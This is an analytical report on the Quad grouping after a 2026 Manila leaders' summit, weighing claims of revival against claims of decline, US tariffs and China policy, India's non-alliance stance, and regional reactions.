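The agencies could spare borrowers duplicate paperwork by sharing the risk of a single loan. Suppose a Philippine company borrows $100 million to equip a data centre, with $60 million going to American suppliers and $40 million to Japanese ones. Normally the company might need guarantees from both countries, with two sets of checks and paperwork. If the American agency guaranteed the whole loan and the Japanese agency reinsured 40 percent of it, the company would deal only with the American agency. If the company defaulted with $50 million still to pay,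 the Japanese agency would bear $20 million of the loss.

The four agencies would have to agree on terms before making joint deals, because India isn't part of the OECD agreement that the United States, Japan and Australia follow. The agreement sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods so that governments don't undercut one another to win sales.

### The case that the Quad has regained its purpose

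Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, gave Business Standard one of the more favourable assessments. She called the plans for surveillance and cyber cooperation "hard-security elements" and welcomed progress in tracking China's activities. She also thought the meeting mattered as a symbol. Without a meeting in 2026, she said, many analysts would have concluded that the Quad was "dying a second death", after its lapse in 2008.

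Hindustan Times' *Beyond the optics of a quiet Quad* (2026) concedes that the summit was brief and largely overlooked, but argues that it advanced practical cooperation on surveillance, logistics, cybersecurity and energy. Dhruva Jaishankar had taken a similar view of the ministers' meeting in May, where he saw several major points of agreement "despite divergent politics and priorities".

DFAT's list of past meetings gives this view some support:

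| Years | Leaders' meetings, including video calls | Foreign ministers' meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 0 | 2 |
| 2021–2022 | 4 | 3 |
| 2023–2024 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 1 | 5 |

Leaders' meetings are rarer than at any time since they began, although the ministers are meeting more often than ever. Business Standard reports that Rubio has kept the Quad on the American agenda, and he has taken part in all five recent ministers' meetings. His interest helps the group now, but a successor might not share it.

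The joint patrol-aircraft exercise in 2027 is the summit plan that best supports Rajagopalan's case, because it involves particular aircraft and a set year. The cyber announcement is much weaker evidence because it doesn't commit anyone to a specific activity.

### The case that it is in decline

By contrast, Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic affairs writer, criticised the May meeting. The Star quotes him as noting that the ministers finished in just over an hour without announcing a summit. He wrote that without the weight of a leaders' meeting, the Quad risked "losing its strategic coherence and punch". The leaders have since met, which answers part of his complaint. But the next ministers' meetings were no longer than the May one, and the Atlanta meeting was shorter.

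A meeting's length is a poor measure of its worth, because officials write most of the text beforehand. Ministers and leaders have to settle the questions that officials can't, such as each country's share of the AI money. The leaders still didn't publish those shares in Manila.

In *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’*, an analysis for Singapore's Straits Times, Dasgupta (2026) reports that experts found the plans for AI and critical minerals vague. Defenders can reply that a short list is easier to finish than a long one, and several projects from the much longer Wilmington list have since disappeared from Quad factsheets. That reply would be stronger if the leaders had given details of the plans they kept. Only two projects in the Manila text, the forum and the aircraft exercise, have even an approximate date.

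### American tariffs and talks with China

Some critics think the United States is the Quad's main problem. Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Business Standard that different branches of the administration were sending different signals. He advised India not to read too much into a Quad statement, because it "represents the State Department, but certainly not the Pentagon".

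The renaming of a US military command gives his view some support. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon renamed its Pacific Command the Indo-Pacific Command, partly to acknowledge India's importance, but it restored the old name in June 2026. The leaders still used "Indo-Pacific" eight times in their short text. Moriyasu probably overstates the split, though, because the US Navy, which is part of the Pentagon, is hosting the exercise in which the Quad's aircraft will fly. A State Department spokesperson also called the Quad "definitely a priority".

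The tariffs did more obvious damage. The Quad has complained about economic coercion, and a tax meant to make India stop buying Russian oil fits that description. Deng and Chu report that experts in China doubted the group's economic agenda because its members' interests diverged.

The dispute seems to have disrupted the Quad's high-level meetings more than its practical work. The foreign ministers did not meet for almost eleven months after July 2025, but India hosted a Quad meeting on ports that October, and in December the four countries completed a field exercise for their disaster relief network.

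American policy towards China is a less predictable problem. Trump's visit to Beijing in May, days before the Quad ministers met in New Delhi, raised doubts about his commitment to the region, The Star reports. If he relaxed chip controls or reduced support for Taiwan in return for Chinese purchases, his partners would bear some of the consequences without having a say. Kagan argues that consulting allies before such talks strengthens the American position. Consultation works only if Trump takes their concerns into account, and the joint text doesn't show whether he will.

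The other members have commercial interests in China too, and Dasgupta lists their trade with China among the risks to the group. A Quad policy that hurt this trade would be hard for any of the four governments to defend at home.

### India's reluctance to join an alliance

Another criticism is that the Quad can never do much about security because India won't promise to fight alongside the others. Ashley Tellis, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general argument in *America's Bad Bet on India* (2023). He expected India to accept American help to become stronger but to stay out of any conflict with China that did not threaten India directly. India had already differed from its partners over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion, and President Biden called its position "somewhat shaky".

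India has moved closer to the other Quad members since a border clash with China killed 20 of its soldiers in June 2020. Later that year it invited Australia back to Malabar, its naval exercise with the United States and Japan. Indian officials have avoided calling Malabar a Quad exercise, even though the same four countries take part. The four countries' agreement to fly patrol aircraft "in a Quad context" in 2027 is therefore a small but real change.

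It is also unclear whether a stricter alliance would serve the Quad's other aims. Open Magazine describes the group as a way for India to work with partners on technology and manufacturing without giving up its strategic autonomy. Australia also plays down the military side. DFAT calls the Quad "a diplomatic partnership" and says its formal name is "the Quad", not the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue. Indonesia, which avoids alliances, would probably accept AI assistance more readily from a diplomatic partnership than from a military pact. And after the 2025 tariffs, few people in New Delhi are likely to think India should depend more on Washington.

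Governments that want closer military cooperation can use other groups. The United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines meet as the "Squad", in which the Philippines takes India's place. The other three members are all treaty allies of the United States.

### Reactions from China and Southeast Asia

China made most of its objections before the leaders met. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing opposed "forming exclusive groupings or engaging in bloc confrontation".

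The Global Times, which had already criticised the Atlanta text in an editorial, published a commentary that warned against meddling in the South China Sea. Deshpande (2026), in *China’s QUAD unease tied to South China Sea insecurities*, took the warning as a sign of weakness, arguing that China's leaders fear looking soft on the South China Sea to their own public. He may be right, but Chinese state media criticise the Quad before most of its meetings, so one more warning is weak evidence of unusual anxiety. He also writes from an Indian point of view and thinks a strong Quad helps contain China.

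Views in Southeast Asia were mixed. The Philippine ambassador to the United States, Jose Manuel Romualdez, wanted more security cooperation. The Star's *Quad confirmed, Manila envoy signals likely ‘Squad’ talks before Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that he expected Squad talks as well and hoped ASEAN would become like NATO, able to handle its own security. The Philippines has more reason than most to want this because of its tensions with Beijing, which Hindustan Times' *Quad Leaders set to unveil economic security initiatives* (2026) noted in its coverage of the summit. ASEAN is unlikely to move in that direction because it decides by consensus and its members have differing ties to China.

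The leaders repeated their ministers' July pledge to support ASEAN's central role. Southeast Asian specialists have been fairly open to the Quad when it offers practical help. In the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's 2022 survey, about 59 percent agreed that a stronger Quad would be constructive for the region. But the question mentioned cooperation on vaccines and climate change, and it came three years before the American aid cuts.
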